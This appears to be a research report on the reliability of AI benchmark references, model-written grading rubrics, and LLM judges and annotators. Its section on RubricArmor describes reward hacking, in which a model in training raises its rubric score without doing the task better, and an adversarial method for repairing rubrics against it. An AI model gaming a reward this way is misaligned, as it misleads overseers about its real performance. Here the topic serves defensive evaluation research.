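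Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. A filter that keeps only the questions marked as failed keeps the 190 that the models really fail. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong references rises from 5% to about 21%.

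FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, had an agent and outside experts compare the answers to 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and that the other 20% depended on interpretation. Published research can be wrong too, so the 30% is not an exact error rate. In a revised version of the benchmark's paper, Phan and colleagues reported that experts in their own check disputed 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's.

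Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the same benchmark before running their experiment and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. They had chosen text questions that required several steps of reasoning and had exact answers, so the error rate may differ for other physics questions.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) re-examined all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts checked each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They approved 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised items had faults only in the formatting or the explanation, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers.

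Models' average accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on items where the researchers had changed the question or the answer. This suggests that faults in the benchmark had caused many of the apparent failures. But the researchers consulted models while making the revisions, so some reference answers may have moved towards answers that models tend to give.

Some of the corrections are debatable. One item concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model guesses the next words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question is what fraction of the guesses the larger model accepts if both models are identical. The original reference was "less than 1" because chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer describing real hardware could defend the original.

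Errors also occur in references that specialists write from a clear template. For *IndoNutriQA*, Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues (2026) had three nutritionists answer eight standard questions about each of 120 patient reports. In a later check of 50 items, three raters flagged three references as wrong or contestable and criticized two more in their comments. One dispute involved percentages of carbohydrate, fat and protein that did not add up to 100. Two of the raters had written references for the dataset, so a fully independent check might have found more problems.

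Models can now find mistakes that leading experts miss. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's Astra at first seemed to have failed several, but the researchers went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

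This kind of check finds an error only where the model and the expert disagree. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

A reference answer can also fall short of its own rubric. HealthBench is a set of health conversations with rubrics and sample answers by physicians. While testing a system that writes rubrics automatically, also called Rubricon, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that the physicians' answers did not score highly under the physicians' rubrics. The researchers therefore gave their system these answers as examples, not as ideal responses.

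Tkachenko and colleagues give neither the scores nor an explanation. The answers may be incomplete, or the rubrics may list more than a physician would normally write to a patient. Either way, a physician's answer is not automatically a good reference. Benchmark makers can look for such conflicts by grading each reference with its own rubric before release. In a check of this kind for L2-Bench, three judges scored the expert references for 48 tasks.

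### When nobody can certify the answer

Expert checking left 689 items uncertain in Zhai and colleagues' review. Some omitted an assumption, some needed rarer expertise, and the experts continued to disagree on others. Among the items that failed the first review, the experts judged 37% of the mathematics answers to be wrong, but left most of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities undecided. This difference is partly due to the project's rules, which sent items in fields with subjective conventions to the uncertain group.

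Adding more experts may not settle the matter. Two of the raters in the nutrition study scored the same 50 model answers, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.78 for factual accuracy but only 0.16 for clinical safety. A single reference answer on safety would therefore mostly reflect one person's judgment.

One partial solution is to check whatever parts of the answer can be checked, which can expose errors but can't prove that the answer is right. In the lease question, the expenses for 2023, 2024 and 2025 must add up to the $21,000 that the customer pays. The reference answer passes, because $7,875 + $10,500 + $2,625 = $21,000. But the incorrect cash-based answer also passes, because $3,000 + $9,000 + $9,000 = $21,000.

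Chandra and colleagues used checkable results to make grading more reliable. One problem requires a formula for the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. The same formula can be written in many ways, so the researchers also asked for its numerical value for two particle masses. A grader can compare these numbers without deciding whether two formulas are equivalent. But the expert still has to supply the right numbers, and a wrong formula could occasionally produce them.

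Another approach is to derive the answer twice, preferably by different methods. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams propose separate repairs for each faulty item, and a final group then chose one repair or combined the two. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with those from a debate between two models. For 96% of the solutions, the two sets of labels agreed on whether the final answer was correct, but where both identified a first faulty step, they matched only 51% of the time. Two derivations by the same model are weaker evidence, for the reason the voting example shows.

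When several answers are reasonable, the item can list each one with the assumption behind it. The answer to one physics question in Humanity's Last Exam depends on how many times engineers assume a material can be loaded before it breaks. The reference answer is based on 10 million cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice. The lease question has a similar weakness, because the accounting standard permits the simplified rule but doesn't require it. Telling the solver to use that rule could fix this.

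A list of acceptable answers can easily omit valid ones. Chandra and colleagues discovered after their final runs that two of their problems did not fully specify their conventions. They changed the answer key to accept the conventions that the tested models had chosen, but a future model could use another valid convention and be marked wrong.

If none of these measures works, the item's makers can label it as uncertain or leave it out. Zhai and colleagues published their uncertain items with notes on the expertise needed to resolve them. *Xpertbench* dropped tasks whose success criteria could not be defined clearly. Dropping such tasks makes the scores more reliable, but the benchmark then covers less of the work in which professionals must decide without a certain answer.

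## Writing grading rubrics

A rubric can accept different good answers, unlike a single reference answer, but writing one takes a lot of expert time. Some datasets have needed hundreds of physicians or bankers to write their rubrics, so developers have a strong reason to try using models instead.

### From criteria to a score

The judge marks each criterion as passed or failed, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Tkachenko and colleagues use this one:

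score = Σ wₖvₖ ÷ Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and vₖ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Some rubrics give negative weights to criteria that describe errors, so an answer that makes those errors loses points. The second sum counts only the positive weights, so a perfect answer scores 1.

In the invented rubric for Anna's tax question, an answer that misses only the August 2027 deadline earns 10 of 15 points, or 0.67. If the rubric also took off four points for telling Anna she has until August 2029, an answer that gave that date instead of the real deadline would score (10 − 4) ÷ 15 = 0.40. If the five original criteria had equal weight, an answer that missed only the deadline would score 0.80, the same as one that missed only the $250,000 limit.

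### What makes a good criterion

Tkachenko and colleagues wrote a guide to good criteria for their rubric-writing system, Rubricon. Their judge gets only the answer and one criterion at a time, not the question, so each criterion has to contain everything the judge needs. The examples in the table are invented.

| Property | Faulty criterion | Better criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Warns adequately about the deadline | Warns that Anna may lose the exclusion if the sale closes after August 2027 |
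| Self-contained | Names the right tax year for each date | States that a sale closing in January 2027 goes on the 2027 tax return |
| Atomic | Gives the $250,000 limit and finds that October 2026 qualifies | Two separate criteria |
| Free of cross-references | Mentions a tax risk not listed above | States that gain above $250,000 is taxable |

The second faulty criterion comes from the rubric for Anna's question at the start of this report. It forces the judge to work out the tax years, and it combines two facts. The guide allows two facts in one criterion only if neither is much use without the other, as with a latitude and a longitude.

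Good individual criteria can still add up to a poor rubric. If every model passes all of them, the scores cannot rank the models. If none of them covers a common mistake, an answer containing that mistake can get full marks. Tkachenko and colleagues also want a rubric to have headroom, meaning that it can still expose flaws in the answers of stronger future models. They aim for the fewest criteria that achieve all this, because each extra one adds grading costs and another chance for the judge to err.

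### How Rubricon builds a rubric

Rubricon, which Handshake AI published in October 2026, works with any language model. It starts by collecting five answers to the question from a strong model and three from a weak one. In the main experiments, these were GPT-5.1 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.1 also wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5 mini was the judge. The system then goes through four steps:

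1. It drafts five rubrics independently, using the question, the strong model's answers and any expert material that comes with the task.
2. It selects the draft whose criteria best separate the strong answers from the weak ones.
3. It adds criteria from four sources. It takes useful ones from the four rejected drafts, and it checks that the rubric covers everything the question explicitly asks for. It also writes a deliberately poor answer that should still pass every criterion, and has a reviewer who cannot see the rubric list the defects. Finally, it writes the best answer it can from the rubric and has a reviewer list what is missing.
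4. It prunes criteria that favor the weak model, along with shallow ones that an evasive answer could pass.

The system then repeats the last two steps.

Rubricon selects and prunes criteria using the strong–weak edge, which is the share of the strong model's answers that pass a criterion minus the share of the weak model's answers that pass it. The judge grades each answer three times, which gives 15 verdicts for the strong model and nine for the weak one.

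| Invented criterion | Strong model | Weak model | Edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that Anna may lose the exclusion after August 2027 | 12 of 15 pass (0.80) | 3 of 9 pass (0.33) | +0.47 | Kept |
| Advises Anna to consult a tax professional | 6 of 15 pass (0.40) | 5 of 9 pass (0.56) | −0.16 | Removed, because it is below the cut-off of −0.10 |

The second criterion may sound reasonable, but here it would reward a stock disclaimer that the weak model uses more often.

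The edge is reliable only if the strong model gives better answers than the weak one. On Anna's real question, only Claude Opus mentioned the deadline. If Rubricon had used Astra as its strong model and Opus as its weak one, the deadline criterion would have had an edge of −1, and the system would have removed the most useful criterion in the rubric. This is less likely when the strong model is much more capable than the weak one, as with GPT-5.1 and Llama. When both models miss a requirement completely, its criterion has an edge of zero and can stay.

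### How close Rubricon comes to expert rubrics

To test the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues collected answers from eight models, several of them newer than GPT-5.1. They ranked the eight answers to each question twice, once by the generated rubric and once by an expert's, and calculated the rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

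Across four benchmarks in professional work, health and consumer advice, the average correlation was 0.428. The next-best method, which repeatedly splits broad criteria into finer ones, reached 0.393. A correlation of 0.43 still leaves a lot of disagreement. For example, a generated rubric would score 0.43 if it swapped the expert's first and fifth choices, second and fourth, and sixth and eighth. The lead over the next-best method is also small on most of the benchmarks. On one, which has only 28 tasks, the difference is well within the margin of error.

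Selecting the best of five drafts raised the correlation only from 0.359 to 0.364. Adding criteria from the other drafts and checking the question for missing requirements did not help on average. The biggest single improvement in the first round came from using deliberately poor answers, which raised the correlation to 0.388. The search for omissions and the pruning raised it to 0.408, and the second round raised it to 0.428. Simply merging all five drafts gave 0.402, but with about 103 criteria per rubric instead of 32.

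Pruning can remove added criteria that make a rubric worse. In one health question, a user asks whether to give over-the-counter medicine to a friend who has eaten peanuts and has a badly swollen throat. The physicians' rubric ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer above Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Rubricon then added a criterion against stating with certainty that the reaction was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude lost points for saying so plainly, and Gemini, which had written that it "could be" anaphylaxis, moved ahead. Pruning removed this criterion and several others, which restored the physicians' order. The correlation for this question fell from 0.61 to 0.42 when the system added criteria, then rose to 0.93 after pruning. The researchers picked this example, and most questions improved much less.

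A coding agent did worse than this fixed procedure. It ran GPT-5.1 with the same question, sample answers and expert material, and could build the rubric by any method, but its average correlation was only about 0.32. Its tools had no network access, so it probably could not run a judge on its drafts to see how they scored real answers. The lower correlation may therefore be due more to the lack of that feedback than to the use of an agent.

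The researchers also used the rubrics to train a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health questions, then tested it on 500 others with physicians' rubrics. The model scored 0.739 when trained with Rubricon's rubrics and 0.708 when trained with those from the next-best method. Two other judges gave lower scores but found a similar difference. The researchers did not train a model on the physicians' rubrics, so the experiment cannot show how much developers would lose by replacing them.

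On two of the four benchmarks, Rubricon received expert material, either step-by-step reasoning or sample answers. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. Handshake AI has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells expert data, but the modest correlations support the advice.

### Attacking the rubric

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the method in *Rubric Armor* around the step that helped Rubricon most. They were worried about reward hacking, in which a model in training learns to raise its score without doing the task better. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

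In each round of RubricArmor, an attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion despite a serious defect. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate model call confirms that the defect matters. A repair agent then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still there. It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

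On nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the next-best method and 70.1% for rubrics from a single prompt. The number of criteria hardly rose, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists. In training experiments with three small models, RubricArmor led in 13 of 15 comparisons.

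RubricArmor's benefit depended on the task and the model. On questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, GLM-5.1's single-prompt rubrics were already 85.4% accurate at identifying the better answer, and RubricArmor added only 0.9 points. On a set of difficult chat questions, it added 5.4 points for the same model. A strong model can often solve a mathematics problem and put the answer in the rubric, but may have more trouble anticipating what a user wants from a conversation.

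The same model also served as attacker, repairer and reviewer, so the attacks will not expose defects it fails to detect.

### Training a model to write rubrics

Rubricon and RubricArmor call a model many times for each question. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains models of 4 to 14 billion parameters to write a rubric in a single call. It trains them first on about 207,000 example rubrics, then on questions without human labels.

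During training, the model writes eight rubrics for a question, and another model writes an answer to fit each one. Each answer then gets a score under every rubric. A rubric earns a high reward if the answer based on it also scores well under the other rubrics, because the rubric then probably covers most of their criteria. It also earns smaller rewards for telling the answers apart and for avoiding duplicate criteria.

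On 700 questions with expert rubrics, the largest GenRubric model reached a rank correlation of 0.457, compared with 0.434 for GPT-5.2 and 0.406 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its rubrics were about twice as long as GPT-5.2's. These figures are not comparable with Rubricon's because the questions, answers and judges differed.

The rubrics were much worse at ranking good answers. When Chen and colleagues kept only the three answers that the expert rubric scored highest for each question, the best correlation fell to 0.21, and the correlation for GPT-5.2 was 0.17. This is a serious weakness for comparing leading models or training a model that is already good.

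The reward also has the same limit as voting on reference answers. If all eight rubrics leave out Anna's deadline, an answer that never mentions it loses no points. Training can teach the model to combine requirements that appear in only some of its drafts, but not to find one that is missing from all of them.

### Where model-written rubrics fail

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (March 2026) reported a much larger gap between models and experts. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, then had experts write a rubric for each question. Two annotators worked independently without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their versions, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

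Judges then had to choose the better answer in each pair. The table shows how often they agreed with the human preference.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge scored at least 22 points higher with the human rubrics than with its own. Guessing would score 50%. The problem is in the model-written rubrics themselves, because people also did worse with them. On a sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and only 61% with Gemini's.

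Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched none of the human ones. Some of the unmatched criteria may have been useful, because Zhang and colleagues counted a match only if two criteria would accept and reject essentially the same answers. Their term for the unmatched criteria, "hallucinations", is therefore too harsh.

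Using more compute to sample additional rubrics or refine them did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed around 57%. Two rounds of refinement raised Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 58.0% to 58.2%. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric.

Many of the failures happened because the model turned the request into a checklist without checking whether the request made sense. One user wanted Java code that could convert any query in SQL, a database language, into the format of a different kind of database. This isn't realistic, so the human rubric required the answer to say so and to define which cases it would handle. The model's rubric required a particular software library and design pattern that the user had never mentioned, so it favored a crude converter presented as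 complete over a partial solution with its limits stated.

Another user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings," without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed.

The same habit is more serious when a model should refuse a request. Gemini 3 Flash chose the preferred answer in only 25% of the safety pairs when it used its own rubrics, compared with 91% when it used human rubrics. Its rubrics often rewarded an answer for doing what the user had asked.

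### Why the studies disagree

Refinement improved Rubricon's results but had almost no effect in RubricBench. One possible reason is that models gain little from criticizing their own rubrics and more from seeing a bad answer get full marks. Yang and colleagues tested a version of RubricArmor in which the attacker described possible defects without writing an actual answer. Its accuracy was only 1.6 points higher than with single-prompt rubrics, compared with 7.0 for the full system.

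This can't be the whole explanation, because Rubricon also did poorly on RubricBench. Tkachenko and colleagues set aside the comparisons in which the two scores were close, about half of them. On the rest, Rubricon chose the preferred answer 59.8% of the time and the coding agent 59.3%. The much better results with human rubrics must depend partly on something that Rubricon's feedback does not supply.

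The difference between Rubricon's rubrics and the annotators' may partly be one of taste. Rubricon's pruning instructions flag criteria that reward an answer for admitting that data is missing instead of making a reasonable assumption, and many criteria that only cover what an answer should avoid. The human rubric for the savings question contains both kinds, so Rubricon might well have removed the criteria that the annotators considered essential. Neither approach is clearly right, because some users would prefer to be asked for the interest rate and others would prefer an estimate with its assumption stated.

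The choice of pairs also made the test harder for models. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. They also kept pairs on which models' reasoning had contained several errors. This explains how some judges without a rubric could do worse than guessing. These choices make RubricBench a useful test of difficult cases, but the gap between human-written and model-written rubrics is probably smaller on ordinary ones.

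The annotators may also have shared priorities, such as honesty about missing information, with the people whose preferences decided which answer was better. If so, the human rubrics had an advantage that rubrics from other experts might lack. Rubricon's tests have a related problem, because they treat the expert rubric as correct. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one benchmark's chemistry tasks after finding vague criteria and inconsistent rules about numerical precision in the experts' rubrics.

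Another limitation is the age of the models. The newest models that wrote rubrics for RubricBench date from late 2025 and early 2026, and Rubricon's main results come from GPT-5.1. None of the studies in this section had Astra or Claude Opus 5 write rubrics. Newer models did not consistently narrow the gap in RubricBench, which was 27 points for GPT-4o-mini, 28 for GPT-5.1 and 22 for Gemini 3 Pro. But models have improved a great deal since then, so the current gap is unknown.

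### How far experts agree with each other

Zhang and colleagues do not report how well the two annotators' original rubrics matched in RubricBench, so it is unclear whether a model that recovers half of an expert's criteria is doing badly or about as well as a second expert would.

The best evidence on this comes from software. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied patches, which are code changes meant to fix a bug. A patch can pass the available tests and still be a bad fix, so developers at Google have to review it. Three of the researchers each wrote rubrics for five bugs, then used them to decide whether 52 patches were valid.

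When people judged the patches with different rubrics, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.31. For example, they interpreted the causes of the bugs differently or disagreed about whether a patch could include unnecessary changes. When two of them used the same rubric, agreement rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. When one person judged the patches twice, using two people's rubrics, agreement between the two sets of verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49. Changing the rubric therefore lowered agreement more than changing the person did.

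The study is small and covers one kind of work, and kappa cannot be compared directly with Rubricon's rank correlations. Still, it suggests that two experts' rubrics would also fall well short of perfect agreement. Anyone reporting how closely a model's rubrics match an expert's should therefore have a second expert write rubrics for some of the same items.

### Editing a model's draft

Shi and colleagues also tested whether developers could save time by correcting rubrics instead of writing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted rubrics for 50 bugs from the bug reports and the fixes developers had made. One developer edited each draft and gave reasons, and another reviewed the changes.

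The developers changed 44 of the 50 draft rubrics. Half of the drafts needed changes equal to 14% of their length or less, and none needed a complete rewrite. Developers deleted material from 39 drafts, reworded parts of 14 and added to only three. The most common problem was an unnecessary demand, such as requiring the patch to be as small as possible. Ten drafts were so close to the known fix that they would have rejected other valid solutions. Nine contained factual errors, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug.

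The edits made the rubrics much more useful. With the draft rubrics, the judge's agreement with the developers' final verdicts on 115 patches was 0.38, about the same as when it had only the known fix. With the edited rubrics, agreement rose to 0.57, and the share of valid patches that the judge accepted rose from 66% to 93%. However, some of the improvement came from the developers having used the same edited rubrics to reach their verdicts. The researchers also did not measure how much time editing saved.

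In RubricBench, by contrast, the main problem was missing criteria, probably because the models saw only the user's request. Gemini had the real fix, which showed it most of what a good patch needed. An expert editing a draft rubric based on a reference answer should therefore look first for requirements that a good alternative answer would fail. If the draft is based only on the question, it makes more sense to look for missing criteria.

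Tkachenko and colleagues had the same problem with references when they tried adding a step to Rubricon that compared answers with an expert's answer and turned the differences into criteria. They dropped the step because the new criteria made requirements out of the expert's particular choices.

### What experts know but do not write down

The experiment with two random human criteria suggests that experts could help a lot without writing a whole rubric. They could name one or two requirements missing from the question and leave the routine criteria to a model. For Anna's question, a tax lawyer might add only the August 2027 deadline.

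Experts can also set the weights. For *Xpertbench*, experts labelled each criterion as essential, important or optional and gave it a weight from 1 to 10. At least one other expert then reviewed the criteria and weights, and senior experts rechecked about 30% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues had a model rate how necessary and how rigid each criterion was in human-written and model-written rubrics. It rated 10% of the human-written criteria as irrelevant to the request, compared with 18% of the model-written ones. In the human-written rubrics, how rigid a criterion was also matched more closely how necessary it was. Because these ratings came from a model, they are only rough evidence that people set better priorities.

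Experts often find it hard to list their criteria, though they apply them whenever they comment on someone's work. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki et al., 2026) tries to recover the criteria from such comments. Its system reads comments that reviewers attached to particular passages and drafts a rubric that might explain them. It then uses the rubric to predict what a reviewer would say about other passages. When a prediction is wrong, the system identifies the criterion that led to it and revises it, for example by limiting when it applies.

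A judge scored the predicted comments from 0 to 10 by how well they matched the real ones. Across nine tasks, the average was 2.9 without a rubric, 4.7 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.9 with the refined version. Showing the model three similar past comments instead of a rubric gave 4.0.

Most of the improvement came from seven tasks in which a model had generated the comments from an existing rubric, so there was a definite set of criteria to find. In cybersecurity, for example, the score rose from 1.2 to 7.4. The other two tasks used real reviewers' comments, and the gains were much smaller. The score rose from 8.0 to 8.7 for student essays and from 3.0 to 3.4 for research proposals, where the results also varied considerably between runs. Yoshida and colleagues therefore recovered criteria much better when someone had already written them down than when reviewers had never put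 them into words.

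## Labelling and grading responses

Once a rubric is written, a person or model has to apply it to every answer. Other labelling tasks, such as sorting customers' messages into 150 categories, need no rubric. Models do both kinds of work far faster and more cheaply than people, but before relying on a model, developers need to know how often it is wrong and in which direction.

### Measuring people first

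Suppose a company has 10,000 chatbot answers to tax questions and wants to know how many leave out a deadline that the client needed, as Astra's answers to Anna did. A model labels all of them. Checking the model takes four steps:

1. Write a guideline with a definition and some borderline cases. It should settle, for example, whether "check for any deadlines" counts as a warning.
2. Build a gold set. Draw a random sample of the answers and have at least three tax experts label each one separately, without seeing the model's label.
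3. Measure how often the experts agree. If they often disagree, revise the guideline and try it on new answers.
4. Compare the model with the experts, using answers that nobody used to adjust the model's prompt.

The fourth step is hard to interpret without the third. A model that agrees with an expert 80% of the time is doing badly if experts agree with each other 95% of the time, but well if they agree only 78% of the time.

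Raw agreement can also be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The table below uses invented numbers to compare the model's labels with the experts' agreed labels on 200 answers.

| | Experts: deadline missing | Experts: no problem | Total |
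|---|---|---|---|
| Model: deadline missing | 44 | 18 | 62 |
| Model: no problem | 4 | 134 | 138 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

The model and the experts agree on 178 answers, so pₒ is 0.89. By chance, both would choose "deadline missing" on 0.31 × 0.24 = 7% of the answers and "no problem" on 0.69 × 0.76 = 52%, so pₑ is about 0.60. Kappa is therefore about 0.73.

### A test for replacing annotators

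*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the model can replace an expert, which a kappa of 0.73 does not settle. The procedure requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one expert annotator at a time. For each answer, the researchers count how many of the remaining experts' labels match the model's label and how many match the left-out expert's. They then calculate how often the model does at least as well as the left-out expert and how often that expert does at least as well as the model, so ties count for both.

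Because people cost more, the model gets an allowance of 20 percentage points against experts, 15 against trained annotators and 10 against crowd workers. Suppose the model does at least as well as an expert on 85 of 100 answers, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 90. The model still wins, because the five-point gap is significantly smaller than the 20-point allowance. The researchers repeat this comparison for every annotator, correcting for multiple tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them. A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

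Calderon and colleagues tested six models from the time of GPT-4o on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some kind of prompt, but the results varied even within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on features of color, such as a bluish glow, but they struggled with shape, such as an irregular border.

The original test requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and measures how agreement changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works with more than two annotators. By default, the model passes if the test shows that its labels raise disagreement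 by less than 10%.

The researchers tested 18 models, 11 of them small open models, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%). This rose to 47% when each model used its best prompt, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the prompt after seeing the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with its best prompt.

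Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on the Loneliness dataset. People agreed almost perfectly on Loneliness, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one human label with a model's lowered it to 0.61 at best. High human agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do the task.

One image dataset had known correct labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. However, Omar and colleagues note that the test cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators. They recommend using it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations even random labels could pass when agreement fell below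 0.1.

### Correcting a count

Model labels that are not good enough to replace human labels can still help to estimate a total. In the tax example, the model marks 30% of all 10,000 answers as missing a deadline. On the 200 answers that experts also labelled, it has 18 false positives and four false negatives, so it overcounts by 14, or 7% of the sample. Subtracting 7 points from 30% gives a corrected rate of 23%.

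This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents it as an alternative to building better judges, since developers accept that the judge is biased and measure the bias. A formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the 95% margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + s² ÷ m)

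Here n = 10,000 is the number of answers, p = 30% is the share of them that the model marked, and m = 200 is the number that experts labelled. The variance of the model's errors, s², is 22/200 − 0.07², or about 0.105, where each false positive counts as +1, each false negative as −1 and each correct label as 0.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 30% | 0.9 points |
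| Experts' 200 labels only | 24% | 5.9 points |
| Model's labels corrected with the experts' | 23% | 4.6 points |

The first row has the smallest margin, but that margin ignores the model's bias. Without the model, experts would have to label about 334 answers to reach a margin of 4.6 points, which is about 134 more than they label with it. Labelling more answers with the model would hardly reduce the margin, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 expert labels.

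A refinement gives the model's labels less weight when they are less reliable. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, with a suitable weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the expert labels alone. In the tax example, the best weight is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 23.3% and a margin of about 4.0 points.

Experts normally have to label a random sample, as *Metric Match* (2026) notes. If they labelled only the 200 answers that were hardest for the model, the model's error on those would probably differ from its error on the rest, and the correction would be wrong. Researchers can give some answers a higher chance of selection, provided that they know those chances and adjust for them. Picking suspicious items for experts to repair is a separate task with different rules.

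The correction fixes the total but doesn't change the individual labels. About 11% of the 10,000 labels would still be wrong, which matters if they become training data. The errors can also distort later analyses, such as a test of whether longer answers miss fewer deadlines. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites earlier work showing that treating a model's predictions as observed facts can bias such results.

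### Grading on a scale

Grading often requires a score instead of a yes or no. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of using a model to assign scores. They tested each one on student essays, difficult biology questions, transcripts of agents trying to order DNA, and chatbots' responses to harmful requests, all of which experts had already scored.

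The researchers measured the average difference between the model's score and the experts', with 0 meaning identical scores. The best combination of method and model had an error of 0.038 on the DNA transcripts, 0.098 on the harmful requests, 0.119 on the essays and 0.120 on the biology questions. On the essays' six-point scale, 0.119 is roughly 0.6 of a point.

The simplest method, putting the whole rubric and the answer into one prompt, gave the lowest error on all four benchmarks. Having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail raised GPT-4.1's error on the harmful requests from 0.098 to 0.436. Tuning the prompt on synthetic answers raised it to 0.469, possibly because the synthetic answers were unlike the real ones.

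Splitting a general scale into weighted criteria didn't help either, so atomic rubrics don't always improve grading. But weaker models sometimes did better when they checked one requirement at a time. On the biology questions, this lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology graded the biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' on the essays, a significant difference, and 1.5 points lower on biology, which could be due to chance. Grading with the model cost less than a thousandth as much.

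This supports the report's recommendation to replace untrained graders, but six people are a small sample. The researchers did not measure a second expert's error in the same way, so it is unclear how close the models came to expert grading. They also left out reasoning models, and newer judges may do better.

### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Developers who lack expert labels sometimes use several judges and treat agreement between them as a sign of quality. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether making judges agree more also brings their judgments closer to people's. Five judges from three companies scored answers against a rubric. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the parts of the rubric they had disagreed on most.

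On a set of news summaries, agreement between the judges (alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but their agreement with experts showed no detectable change. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen parts left agreement between the judges almost unchanged. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, the rewriting had no effect large enough to meet the researchers' preset criteria, though in the medical test it affected only 15% of the cases.

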